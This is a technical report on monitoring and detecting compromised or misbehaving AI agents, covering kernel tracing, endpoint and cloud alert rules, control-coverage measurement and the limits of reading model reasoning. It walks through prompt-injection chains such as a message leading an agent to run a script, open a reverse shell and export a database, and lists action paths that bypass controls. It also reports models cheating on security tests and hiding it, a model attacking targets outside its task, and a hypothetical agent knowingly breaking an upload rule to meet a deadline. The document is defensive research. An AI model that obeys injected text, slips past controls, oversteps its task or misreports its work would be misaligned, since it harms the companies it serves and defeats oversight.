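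The results depended heavily on what the attack tried to make the agent do. With every model, at least 73% of attacks failed when they tried to make the agent run the attacker's commands, disclose credentials or leak internal build information. When attacks arrived in files, search results or web pages and led to ordinary-looking reads and requests, fewer than half failed with each model except Opus, which refused nearly all of them by itself. Most false alarms occurred with GLM, where Argus flagged 12 of 43 harmless tasks, including all five that involved web content. Kashyap and colleagues attribute this to addresses the agent worked out during the task, like the supplier's server in the import job.

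Argus runs only on Linux and follows a single agent's process tree. It can't connect the actions of separate agents that communicate through messages or shared files. It also doesn't cover attacks that use only permitted operations, such as putting false figures into a report that the user asked the agent to edit.

### Endpoint rules for AI tools

The makers of EDR products, which monitor office computers, now write rules specifically for AI tools. For example, *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025), a rule from the search and security software company Elastic, raises an alert when a listed AI tool, such as Claude, Cursor or Codex, opens, creates or changes a sensitive file. The rule's list of sensitive files covers browser password stores, cloud credentials and the files that a command shell runs when it starts.

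The rule wouldn't flag the import job, because an ordinary settings file isn't on its list. On Linux, Elastic's product doesn't yet give the rule records of files being opened, so an agent can read an existing credential there without triggering it. The rule also checks only the program that touches the file. Agents often work through a shell or a script, and Elastic has other rules for those descendant processes. Elastic says harmless alerts can come from security scans that use AI and from development work in which an AI tool opens a credential file while analysing code.

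A later rule from Elastic (2026) works on alerts instead of raw events. It uses process ancestry, as AgentSight does, to group the alerts that Elastic's endpoint product has raised on processes descended from an AI tool. If at least two different detections occur under the same AI process, the rule raises a single critical alert that lists the name of each detection, the command lines, the user, and the times of the first and last alerts. Without the rule, an analyst might receive one alert about a script and another about a download, with nothing to show that both came from the same agent. Builds, package installations and approved scripts are a large part of what developers use coding agents for, and Elastic warns that these can also trigger the rule.

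Some rules are based on habits that developers have since abandoned. Elastic's *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* detects AI tools that start a compiler, on the grounds that it is unusual for them to compile code autonomously. But Zheng et al. and Bao et al. both chose compiling as a typical job for a coding agent.

*When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, measures how often this overlap occurs, using the blocking rules that AI agents set off on customers' Windows machines during seven days in June 2026. Measured by machines affected, 56.2% of the hits involved access to credentials and 28.8% involved running code. In one case, a browser automation add-on decrypted the browser's saved credentials, as a thief would. In another, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official site and switched to a different tool when a rule blocked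 the download. Analysts used to treat that kind of persistence as a sign of a human attacker.

Sophos considers the browser case almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule was right to block it, because decrypting saved credentials is risky whoever does it. The company published only percentages, not the number of machines or the number of agent sessions that set off no rules, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate from its data.

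Elastic investigated a case in which it couldn't tell from several days of records whether an attack had happened. On July 23, 2026, shells running under Claude Code on a developer's Mac sent login details to a temporary public web address. They also opened a tunnel that exposed a program on the laptop to the internet, and installed a startup item to keep the tunnel running. Several rules raised alerts, including one for AI tools that make themselves start automatically, but no rule covered the whole sequence. Related alerts had begun three days earlier, but Elastic's rule for combining alerts searches only nine minutes of data at a time.

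An intruder might have done all of this to keep control of the laptop, or a developer might have asked Claude Code to do it so they could check a private dashboard from elsewhere. Elastic left both explanations open and advised analysts not to dismiss such alerts just because a trusted coding agent is involved. Seeing the developer's request to Claude Code would help decide between the two explanations. But macOS has no equivalent of the eBPF recording that AgentSight uses on Linux, so an investigator would have to look for the request in the session files that Claude Code saved.

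## Following the effects into cloud accounts and joining the evidence

If the login details that left the developer's Mac included a cloud key, someone could have used the key from another computer, and no record on the Mac would show it. The cloud provider's log probably would, because requests to a cloud account go through the provider whichever machine sends them. But that log mixes an agent's requests with those of employees and ordinary programs, so an investigator has to work out which entries belong to the agent and what led to them.

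### One entry in a cloud log

AWS CloudTrail logs requests to an AWS account. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) includes a CloudTrail entry from a test in which Amp, a coding agent running on a laptop, made a request to AWS.

| Detail | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Identity | A role made for the test, in a session named after the user and Amp |
| Person and agent | The user, the agent, the identifier of the agent's conversation, and the laptop's serial number |
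| Request | GetCallerIdentity, which returns the identity that the caller is using |
| Resource | None, because this request doesn't act on one |
| Time | 11:22:45 UTC on 1 December 2026, one second after the session began |
| Source | The laptop's internet address and the name of Amazon's command-line program |

A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. An entry for a database export would normally also name the database and the storage bucket (a cloud container for files) that receives the copy. It wouldn't include the agent's prompt or the ID of the process that sent the request.

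Most entries also lack details about the person and the agent. Steele added them with a new Amazon feature that carries facts about the caller into the log. Coding agents already provide such facts to the programs they start. Claude Code, for example, sets a variable containing its session identifier. A small signed program on the laptop reads the variable and passes it to the service that issues the login. If someone later finds that a storage bucket has been deleted, they can trace the deletion to the conversation that caused it. Steele describes agent detection as best-effort, because a malicious agent could hide the clues, and intends the method for improving operations rather than for security.

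### How a program comes to hold a cloud identity

A program needs credentials to make these requests. A developer may have left a long-term key in a file, like the password in the import job's settings file. A rented cloud machine usually doesn't need a stored key, because the company can assign the machine a role. Programs on the machine can then request temporary credentials from the metadata service, which responds only to requests from that machine. A hostile script that an agent runs there can request them too.

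This exchange links the machine's records to the cloud's. A recorder in the kernel can show which process contacted the metadata service, and the resulting session in CloudTrail is normally named after the machine. An investigator can therefore trace a cloud request to a machine and look there for processes that asked for credentials beforehand. The match to a particular process is loose, because programs on one machine generally receive the same credentials until the service renews them. Wiz's *Top AWS re:Invent Announcements for Security Teams in 2025* reports that Amazon's software library now notes in each request how the program got its credentials, so CloudTrail can show whether they came from the metadata service. The calling program supplies that note, so it is weaker evidence than the rest of the CloudTrail entry.

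Software routinely fetches credentials this way, so a fetch alone is a poor basis for an alert. One of Elastic's rules, reproduced in the detection.fyi rule catalogue, matches only when a language runtime such as Python, or a program in a package folder, opens a developer's secret file and then contacts a metadata service within one minute. The rule excludes cloud credential files because legitimate software reads those before trying the metadata service.

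### From a prompt to a database export

The cloud security company Wiz has published an example that spans all of these records. In Wiz's *AI Runtime Threat Detection*, an attacker messages a publicly accessible agent, telling it to download and run a script. The script tries to access credentials and open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that gives the attacker a command line on it. Wiz's *AI Threat Readiness Pillar 4* lists the alerts in order, starting with one about a suspicious input to a Claude Sonnet model. Alerts about processes on the machine followed within seconds, and the last alert reported an unusual database export to a bucket outside the company.

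The table combines the alerts that Wiz describes with what each kind of recorder could normally hold.

| Step | Model's input and output | Machine | Cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends the message | The full text, which Wiz flagged | An ordinary incoming request | At most, a routine call to the model |
| The agent runs the script | The request to run it, but perhaps not its contents | Python starts an interactive shell, looks up known malicious domains, and apparently opens a reverse shell | Usually nothing |
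| The script reaches credentials | Nothing, unless they pass through the model | A file read or a connection to the metadata service | Nothing until someone uses them, then GetCallerIdentity |
| The attacker exports the database | Nothing | Perhaps an encrypted connection to the provider | The role, the export request, the database and the outside bucket |

The flagged message alone would suggest an attempted prompt injection, but a public agent may receive many that have no effect. The shell and the malicious domains would suggest that an intruder controls the machine, but wouldn't show how the intruder got in, since a flaw in the web server could produce the same processes. An attacker might call GetCallerIdentity to find out what a stolen credential belongs to, but the call means little in isolation because Steele's harmless test made the same request. From the export alone, an investigator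 couldn't tell a stolen key from a dishonest administrator or an approved transfer to a supplier.

The joined record gives a much better explanation. It shows that a message told the agent to run a script, the agent's process started a shell, requests were made under that machine's role, and one of them copied a database to a stranger's bucket. The security team then knows which conversation to read, which machine to isolate and which data was copied, and that changing the administrator's password won't help.

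Wiz explains only in general terms how it joins the evidence, saying that it links a process on the machine to the roles the process uses in the cloud. Linking the message to the process is harder if many people are using the agent at once. Either the harness must pass an identifier from the conversation to the command, or the link must be guessed from timing and wording, as AgentSight does.

Wiz's example also doesn't quite fit its argument. Wiz says that checking prompts isn't enough because the request to run a script may look harmless, yet the first alert in the example came from checking the prompt. If the message had looked harmless, the chain of alerts would have begun with the shell. An investigator could still have found the message, provided the company had kept the full text of inputs that raised no alert.

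This is a vendor's account of its own product. Wiz calls the example real but doesn't say whether it happened to a customer or in a demonstration. One post attributes the domain lookups to the machine and the other to the cloud, probably because either can record them. Wiz's automated investigator judged the activity malicious with high confidence, but one correct verdict on a case the vendor chose is weak evidence of accuracy. Neither post gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

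### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google alert on

The three largest cloud providers sell their own alerts for AI applications. We can infer from their documentation which parts of Wiz's example each provider's alerts might catch.

| Provider | Inputs | Alerts that could fit the example | Limits that the provider states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | CloudTrail events, including verdicts from Amazon's guardrail | Direct prompt injection; a machine's credentials used elsewhere | The injection alert requires a guardrail, and availability varies by region |
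| Microsoft | Prompts, replies, tool results and details of each request | Jailbreak attempt; credentials in a model's reply; unusual tool call | The agent alerts are in preview, and valid requests can trigger the alert for unusual access |
| Google | Processes, scripts and libraries in the agent's environment; audit logs | Unexpected shell; reverse shell; token from the metadata service; database export to an outside bucket | The alerts are in preview, and the recorder can take a minute to start |

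Amazon launched its AI Protection service on 14 July 2026, according to Classmethod's *Amazon GuardDutyの新機能「AI Protection」を有効化してAIワークロードの脅威検知を試してみた* (2026). AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes three alerts, all of low severity by default. The first compares each identity's use of models with its past use, including the request type, model, source address and network, and calling program. The second looks for abnormal token counts combined with other unusual signals. The third appears when Amazon's guardrail detects a direct prompt attack with high confidence. None is for indirect injection, such as a hostile customer's note on order 4471.

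These alerts name the identity that called the model, which an investigator can then search for in the rest of CloudTrail. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* says the service collects its events through a channel that the account's owner can't alter, so it doesn't depend on the company's own logging settings. A separate plan covers changes that could hide an attack, such as removing a guardrail or switching off the logging of model calls.

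Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists 17 alerts for AI applications and 12 for agents. Most of them concern the text of a conversation, dangerous web addresses, or the address and program from which a request came. One agent alert covers malicious links in a tool's results, so it can catch some hostile material that the user never typed. *Extending Defender's AI Threat Protection to Microsoft Foundry Agents* (danielavillarreal, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, claims broader protection, including against compromised privileges and deceptive behaviour by agents, but none of the 12 agent alerts is specifically for an agent that deceives its users. The post also says that the product automatically correlates agent alerts with wider threats, but it doesn't explain how.

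Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* comes closest to covering the later steps of Wiz's example, but only for agents that run on Google's own hosting service. Trained classifiers check Bash and Python scripts, other detectors look for reverse shells, and others analyze the audit logs. Google rates fetching a token from the metadata service as low severity and exporting a database to an outside bucket as high. The overview lists no alert for the attacker's message itself.

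Two of Google's limits would matter in an attack this fast. Wiz's machine alerts came within seconds of the message, so if the agent's environment had just started, the recorder might not yet have been running. Google also stores nothing from its process monitoring unless it identifies an incident. That protects customers' data, but if the export raised the first alert, an investigator couldn't use this monitor to look up the earlier processes.

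None of the providers' pages includes a detection rate. The closest thing to an outside assessment is from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which in April 2025 rated how well Microsoft's AI alerts cover known attack techniques. It rated coverage "partial" for exposed credentials and "significant" for hijacked cloud services. The Center was judging what the alerts are designed to catch, not measuring how they performed against attacks.

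### Rules against stolen model access

The provider's log is also the main place to spot LLMjacking, the security industry's name for running models on a company's stolen credentials. In October 2026 Elastic published several rules for it, which detection.fyi also reproduces:

- One identity calls models on Amazon's Bedrock service from at least three countries and three internet addresses.
- The same identity calls models from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time.
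- A user or program calls Google's models from a network it hasn't used in the past 14 days.
- A highly privileged identity that hasn't done so in the past seven days retrieves or regenerates the keys to a Microsoft AI account.

Only the last rule can raise an alert before the thief starts using models and running up the bill. None of the rules requires the text of the prompts.

Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* depends on the order of events, like the rules for agents' traces. It matches when someone lists the available models and then calls one with the same long-term key within 15 minutes. A thief may do this to find out what a key can reach, but a developer trying out the service may do the same. The advice on detection.fyi is to check whether the key belongs to a known developer working from a familiar address. Moving all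 such work to temporary roles would remove these false alarms, because any use of a long-term key would then be suspicious.

Comparisons with past use work best for a program that always runs in one place and calls one model, and are much less informative for a key shared by a travelling sales team. Elastic hasn't published detection or false-alarm rates with these rules.

### Why records fail to join

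**Companies often run many programs, including agents, under a single role.** Teleport, which sells identity software, gives the example of a log that shows a service role listing storage buckets but not which employee asked for it. By default, Amazon's hosted gateway for agents identifies itself to the tool it calls but doesn't identify who was behind the request. The notes for a detection.fyi rule on bursts of failed tool calls warn that the failures can be attributed only to the gateway, so one attacker probing a tool looks the same as a broken tool failing for everyone.

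AWS's *How to relate IAM role activity to corporate identity* (2021) describes a partial remedy, an attribute that keeps the name of the original person or application while a role is in use. In December 2026 Amazon previewed separate identities for individual agents. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that these come with short-lived credentials, some lasting at most an hour and others 12 hours by default. 최 (2026) reports in *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* that Amazon's virtual desktops for agents now log the agent and the employee it acts for as two identities. These features make it much easier to tell agents apart, but they don't show whether an agent was following its user or a hidden instruction. If someone steals an agent's credentials, the thief's actions also appear under that agent's identity.

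Logs and alerts may lack the evidence an analyst needs. The detection.fyi rule *AWS Bedrock Model Prompt or Completion Containing Credentials* works only if the company logs its model calls and includes their text. According to Microsoft's setup guide, including suspicious passages in an alert is optional, so an analyst may learn that an attack occurred without seeing the words. Microsoft's *Overview*, an older preview page, warned that turning off the content filter could weaken the alerts that depend on it. According to AWS's *Finding details*, information about a machine may be absent if the machine has stopped or the request went to another region. This could be a common gap, because many agents run on machines that exist for only minutes.

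Microsoft notes that alerts based on network traffic can take longer to appear than alerts about processes. A rule that searches only the last few minutes of logs may therefore run before some of the evidence has arrived. Alerts can also appear in a different order from the events that triggered them. Wiz's sequence, in which the model alert fired first and the cloud alert last, is convincing only if the event timestamps show the same order.

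**Part of the chain runs in systems that other parties control.** CloudTrail can record the name of the outside bucket, but the log of what happens in it belongs to the bucket's owner. A tool server run by another company leaves a similar gap. In the postmark-mcp case, a customer's cloud log could at most have shown a connection to the email service, which was the expected destination. Getting the other company's records may take a support request or a court order, and those records may not use any of the same identifiers.

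**Unrelated events happen close together.** AWS says its general alerts for unusual requests can group several requests that one identity made at around the same time. This is sensible when only one program uses each identity. But suppose 40 agents share a role that makes six harmless database exports an hour, at random times. If a text filter wrongly flags a customer's message, the chance that at least one export follows within five minutes is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. When one does, a rule that joins events by identity and time would make the false alarm and the routine export look like a theft.

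Reducing the window to one minute lowers the chance to about 10%, but the rule would then miss an attacker who waits two minutes. A shared identifier would work better. If each export carried the identifier of the agent's conversation, as the request in Steele's test did, the rule could ignore exports from other conversations, however close in time they were.

### Effects outside every log

Even a complete set of the company's logs covers only its own systems. Suppose the assistant emails a customer list to an outsider. The harness records the tool call, the machine records a connection, and the mail service records that the recipient's server accepted the message. None of these records can show whether the recipient read the list, sold it or deleted it unopened. The exported database raises the same problem, because the bucket's owner can copy it repeatedly without sending another request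 to the victim's account.

People also act on what agents send them. If the assistant emails a supplier's altered bank details to a clerk at another firm, any payment the clerk makes appears in that firm's bank records, and the assistant's company may first hear of it from a complaint. If the assistant sends order 4471 to a stranger's address, the company can see the changed record and perhaps a courier's delivery confirmation, but it must ask the customer whether the parcel arrived.

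## How much of a run each monitoring position covers

Some of an agent's actions go unchecked even on a company's own machine, because they take a route the company's checks don't cover. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) describes a framework that measures this gap by determining which of an agent's actions a control has the chance to evaluate. A control is software that checks actions while the agent runs, such as a gateway in front of the tool servers or a policy engine in the kernel.

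### Paths, arrangements and outcomes

In the import job, the harness's permission system can check the command that starts the altered connection test, but not the test's own connection to the attacker's server. An action path is the route by which a model's decision takes effect, and Toyoda and colleagues count the command and the connection as two separate paths.

The researchers list 15 paths in nine families. Some actions happen inside the harness's own process, and others happen in programs it starts or over network connections that don't go to a tool server. Calls to tool servers account for several paths, because a server can be remote or local and one tool can call another. The remaining paths include work handed to another agent, work left for later, and effects that occur without an ordinary tool call. The researchers compiled the list in discussion with two AI models, with each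 side proposing paths and reviewing the other's. Another team might have divided the paths differently and counted 12 or 20.

The paper then describes eight arrangements of controls, based on where existing products operate, and works out what should happen on each path. An action is "checked" if its path crosses a point where a control can decide on it. It is "prevented" if something outside the policy stops it, such as a firewall that blocks all other outgoing traffic. It is "bypassed" if neither happens. Some results depend on the set-up, for example on whether a second agent inherits the first one's rules.

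| Arrangement | Paths checked | Paths prevented | Depends on set-up | What the check can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for web tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | Full text of requests passing through it |
| Same, with other outgoing connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | Same |
| Same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | Same |
| Harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | Tool name, arguments and session |
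| Permission system plus gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both sets of details |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

A gateway checks only one of the 15 paths, but agents don't use all the paths equally. If both of the order assistant's tools are on a remote web server, all its actions take that path. A coding agent that can run any command might use most of the 15 in an afternoon. A company therefore needs to count the paths its own agent can take.

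Five paths bypass every arrangement that doesn't include monitoring in the kernel. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining the other controls gives a company more details to inspect but no extra coverage. That follows for those five paths, but their results for the other paths look inconsistent. Three paths depend on the set-up when a gateway is used alone, but only one does when a permission system is added. Adding a permission system shouldn't reduce what the gateway can check.

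### Comparing a control's log with the kernel's

A control's log omits actions that never reached the control, so guardscope checks the log against kernel records from Tracee, a separate eBPF sensor. If the kernel records show a file being written and the control logged no decision about it, the action bypassed the control. If the control logged a refusal, the kernel records should not show the action taking effect.

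To make runs comparable, the researchers replay a fixed list of actions through a real harness, without a language model. Before each run, they try an action that the policy must refuse and wait until the control has refused it and logged the refusal. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would look as if the agent had bypassed it. Requests to tool servers carry an identifier that the control has to copy into its log, so invented entries can be detected. Actions that reach no control have no such log entry, so guardscope identifies them by their target, such as a particular file.

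Kernel records suit this purpose because the agent shouldn't be able to tamper with them. Researchers can match the records to tool calls and filter out other programs' activity in a test where they chose every action in advance, but this would be harder on a live machine.

The measured results matched the predictions for the kinds of action tested. Together, the harness's permission system and a gateway checked all seven tool calls in the test. The other eight actions, which involved files, programs and direct connections, took effect without any policy decision.

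### The price of the kernel's wider coverage

The kernel position covers the most paths but provides the least information about what an action means. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a "semantic gap" between the level at which people state a policy and the level at which the system has to enforce it. For example, the kernel can control which files a browser may write, but the browser has to decide which cookies to send to a website.

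Joos and Pradel (2026) show in *AgentBouncer* that a program installing a package and one sending stolen data to an attacker can look the same in the kernel, as a connection to some address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Their system adds context by evaluating each system call alongside the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. It also routes web traffic through a proxy that can read the requests.

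AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per harmless coding task. Fixed rules settled about 97% of them, and for nearly all the rest AgentBouncer reused an earlier verdict from the same run. A language model decided the remaining 7.8 per task. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every decision to the model would have taken 25.5 hours per task.

### One kernel-level product on 15 actions

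ActPlane is a kernel-level policy engine that shares some developers with AgentSight. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) began by studying the instruction files for coding agents in 64 software projects. Of 1,361 policies in those files, about 45% concerned commands, file access, connections or the order of events, which a kernel-level engine can enforce. Many policies also required knowledge of the project. For example, "Run the tests before committing" can't become a kernel rule until someone specifies which command runs the tests.

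In ActPlane, an agent that has read the project writes the rules, and ActPlane enforces them from inside the kernel. Labels on processes and files let a rule depend on earlier events, much as AgentLoupe's labels connect an action to an earlier prompt. An agent can add rules for itself but can't weaken those loaded before it started. When ActPlane stops an action, it sends the agent an explanation, such as a reminder to run the tests first.

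Toyoda and colleagues ran ActPlane on their 15 test actions. It checked seven, allowing six and denying one by killing a program as it started. It missed the other eight: all seven tool calls and one direct network action.

This is well short of the 13 paths the kernel position could cover in principle. Tool calls to a separate server pass through the kernel as data sent over a network connection or a local channel. But a kernel control can act only at the hooks its developers have chosen, and the hooks deployed in this run didn't cover the tool-call channels. ActPlane missed the network action because of a documented gap in its hooks. Thirteen is therefore the most paths the position could cover, and a product may cover far fewer.

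The result also applies to only one version of the Linux kernel on one machine. ActPlane failed to load on two other versions that the researchers tried. The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths. The predictions for the other 11 paths, including every result that depends on the set-up, are based only on analysis.

### A checked action can still be misjudged

Guardscope counts an action as "checked" if a control had the chance to decide on it, even if a badly written rule then let a password leave the company. Its results therefore measure coverage, and judging the quality of the decisions requires recall and the false-alarm rate.

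Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane's decisions on 190 prepared runs of coding work, 114 of which broke a project's rules. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three controls that work at the level of tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. Most of ActPlane's advantage came from violations inside a script or another program. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant runs.

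The agent that wrote the rules revised them once after seeing which violations ActPlane had missed, and detection rose to 94.7%. Only the rules had changed, so most of the original misses came from poor rules rather than a lack of coverage. The improvement is probably overstated, because the researchers tested the new rules on the same runs that had exposed the mistakes.

A second test used 361 workplace tasks, 106 of which an unprotected agent completed unsafely. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those and missed it in 28. It also triggered on 16% of the tasks that the unprotected agent had completed safely. Missing coverage contributed to the failures in this test. Some of the harm was in the wording of a message or the contents of a file, which ActPlane doesn't judge, and some was a change inside another service, where its hooks don't reach.

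Joos and Pradel's comparison shows why a control needs both coverage and enough information to judge what it covers. They combined 340 attacks with ordinary coding tasks and measured how often each attack took effect. The last column comes from separate runs without attacks.

| Defence | What it judges | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tool calls affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | None |
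| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard on tool calls | Each tool call, with the original request | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.8% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls before they happen, with their context | 10.6% | 3.4% |

Llama Guard stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing most of the agent's work. AgentBouncer's 3.4% figure counts every harmless tool call in which it denied at least one operation. Most of those calls still worked, and only 0.25% failed.

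AgentSentinel can detect a connection to an attacker's server but can't read the web address or the data in the request. It classified the connection as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, while AgentBouncer made that mistake in two. The attack set favours defences that check system calls, since half of the attacks came from a malicious tool or repository that left no sign in the agent's trace. The results would differ for an assistant that never runs code.

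### Combining layers

Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, such as harness permissions with kernel monitoring. In their results, the permission system and gateway together checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Nobody ran all three together, but the separate results suggest that the combination could check 14 of the 15 actions. In principle, the kernel can monitor at least part of every path except work that stays inside the harness's process, which the harness's own permission system can check.

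In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions with both a kernel trace and the application's own records, and sorted the attacks into 12 types by what a recorder could observe. Kernel records were useful on their own. But for some attack types, they were poor at separating attacks from harmless work while application records did it well, and for other types the reverse was true. Detectors that used both kinds of record generally did better than those that used one.

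Two features of that study probably make detection look easier than it would be in practice. Each session ran in its own container, so nobody had to separate its roughly 3,500 kernel events from those of other programs. A session also counted as malicious only if the attack's effect appeared in the records, so the results can't show how many attacks would escape both layers. Even so, typical malicious and harmless sessions looked much alike on the most useful kernel measurements, and the two groups differed mainly in their extreme values.

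When an application uses several controls, they may not all apply a policy in the same way. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested this on Oathpost, Shaw's own system, which can check actions in the agent's code, at a tool gateway, at a network proxy, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. In 1,865 comparisons of the last three with the first, the decision and the reasons matched every time.

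That comparison excluded many of the 1,540 test cases because the gateway couldn't carry 1,195 of them, the coding agent's hook 1,188 and the network proxy 367. Most of the exclusions at the gateway and the hook came from how the test software was configured. The products' own limits accounted for 317 cases at the gateway, 331 at the hook and all 367 at the proxy.

These gaps matter even when a control checks an action. A rule might allow connections only to approved destinations, but the gateway can't apply it unless someone has configured the gateway to pass on each tool's destination. Without that information, Oathpost marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the call unless another rule forbids it. The decision record includes this result, so a company can find the problem by searching its logs for destination rules marked "not applicable".

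## What monitoring cannot tell about the model's internal reasoning

A company could record every path its agent can take and still not know why the agent took a particular one. The calculations behind that choice happen inside the model, and most companies that use AI cannot access them.

### Three levels of access

At the lowest level of access, a company has only the text that enters the model and the text and tool calls that come out. At the next level, it also has some of the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, either in full or as a summary. The highest level adds the model's internal state, which is the numbers it computes while it runs. Only whoever runs the model can record those numbers. That is the provider for a rented model, and the company itself for an open model on its own machines.

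Most companies rent their models, so they can monitor only the reasoning that the provider chooses to return. According to OpenAI's developer guide, customers can see how many reasoning tokens a model used but not the tokens themselves. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, and that a different model writes the summary. In Google's *Gemini thinking*, each step of a Gemini model's reasoning has just two fields, an encrypted signature and an optional summary. By contrast, OpenAI lets anyone download gpt-oss, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to developers how to handle the full text of that model's reasoning.

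| Models | Full reasoning text | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | Withheld | On request, sometimes only after OpenAI has verified the customer's organisation |
| Anthropic's Claude | Withheld | On request for recent models, by default for older ones |
| Google's Gemini | No field for it | On request, and sometimes empty |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Available to whoever runs the model | Not needed |

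All three providers can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, so that the model can continue from it in the next call. A company can store the encrypted reasoning, but only the provider can read it. The company could ask the model to repeat its reasoning in the reply, but Anthropic warns that several Claude models might refuse.

Access to models' reasoning has narrowed over time. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. With a hosted model, detectors that depend on written reasoning, such as AgentTracer, would have to work from a summary or from nothing. AgentSight can't recover the missing reasoning, because its "intent stream", as Zheng and colleagues call it, contains only the text of prompts and replies. Even a company that runs gpt-oss can lose the reasoning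 by accident. OpenAI tells developers to drop old reasoning from the model's input once the model has given a final answer, so the harness has to save a separate copy for the trace.

### One trace, three possible causes

Suppose an employee asks an agent to get the September stock report to the company's auditors by five o'clock. The trace contains three tool calls.

| Step | Tool call | Result |
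|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the mailbox for the auditors' details | An email address, and a message asking people to use a certain upload site for large files |
| 2 | Email the report to the auditors | Rejected because the file is too large |
| 3 | Upload the report to the site in the message | Accepted |

The agent then replies that it has uploaded the report for the auditors. But the auditors don't use that site, and the developers' standing instructions forbid uploads to sites the company hasn't approved.

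A stranger may have sent the message hoping an agent would find it, which would make this an injection. Or the message may have come from the firm that prints the company's annual report, and the model mistook it for a message from the auditors. Or the model may have worked out that the site wasn't the auditors' and that its instructions prohibited using it, but used it anyway because nothing else would meet the deadline. The message could be worded the same in all three cases, and the three tool calls would be identical.

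The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before their release, makes a similar distinction. Its *Technical primer* (2026) names three things that effective monitoring can detect: mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. The upload to the wrong site is easy to detect as an unauthorised action, but it is much harder to establish whether it was also a mistake or part of a strategy.

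Evidence from outside the trace can answer part of the question. If the upload site belongs to a stranger who also sent the message, an attack is likely. If it belongs to the printer, the company can rule out an attack, but it still can't tell a misunderstanding from a deliberate breach, because the two differ only in what happened inside the model. Even finding an attacker doesn't fully establish the cause, since the model could have mistaken the stranger's site for the auditors' without treating the message as an order.

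If an investigator reran the task without the message after a suspected injection, the upload would probably disappear whatever the cause, because the model would no longer have the address. A better experiment would keep the message and state that the site belongs to the printer. If the agent then stopped uploading the report there, a misunderstanding would be the more likely explanation. But reruns would only show how the model tends to behave, not what happened in the original run.

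The company could also ask the agent, but the answer may not be reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave five leading models a set of security tasks and all five cheated. Most of the models did not admit it when the testers asked.

A deliberate breach is a plausible explanation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which testers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only to complete a security evaluation, but the model also attacked targets outside the task. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A language model simulated everything the agent touched, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the results show what the model attempts but not how often customers would see it happen.

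### What the company can do without knowing the cause

Much of the response to the upload is the same whatever the model's reasoning was. The company should ask the site to delete the report, change any passwords in it, tell the auditors that they don't have it yet, and block uploads to unapproved sites. It may also want to suspend the agent.

Preventing a repeat is different, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

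| Cause | What would make a repeat less likely |
|---|---|
| Injection | Removing the message from every mailbox, searching for similar ones, and watching for the sender's next attempt |
| Misunderstanding | Giving the agent the auditors' real upload address, and showing it clearly who sent each message |
| The model's own choice | Checking other runs in which the agent met an obstacle, reporting the case to the model's maker, or changing models |

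If the cause was the model's readiness to break a rule under time pressure, the company may delete the message and still face another breach, involving a different site or a different rule. Blocking uploads would prevent uploads to other sites, but not violations of other rules.

AISI faced this problem in 2026, when agents in one of its security tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes AISI made before resuming its riskiest tests. Real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access would reduce the harm whatever caused the agents' behaviour. The third change, a review of how AISI designs the tests, depends more on the cause, since it is based on the possibility that the task or its setting may have encouraged the behaviour.

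### How far to trust written reasoning

If the company had the full reasoning text, it might find that the model had written that the site wasn't the auditors'. That would be strong evidence of a deliberate breach. If the model had instead called it the auditors' site, that would suggest a misunderstanding, but less strongly, because a model's reasoning text doesn't necessarily include everything that determined its action.

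In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for reading a model's chain of thought despite its limits. When a model reasons in human language, a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. They acknowledged that such a monitor would miss some misbehaviour, and warned that developers' training choices could remove this opportunity.

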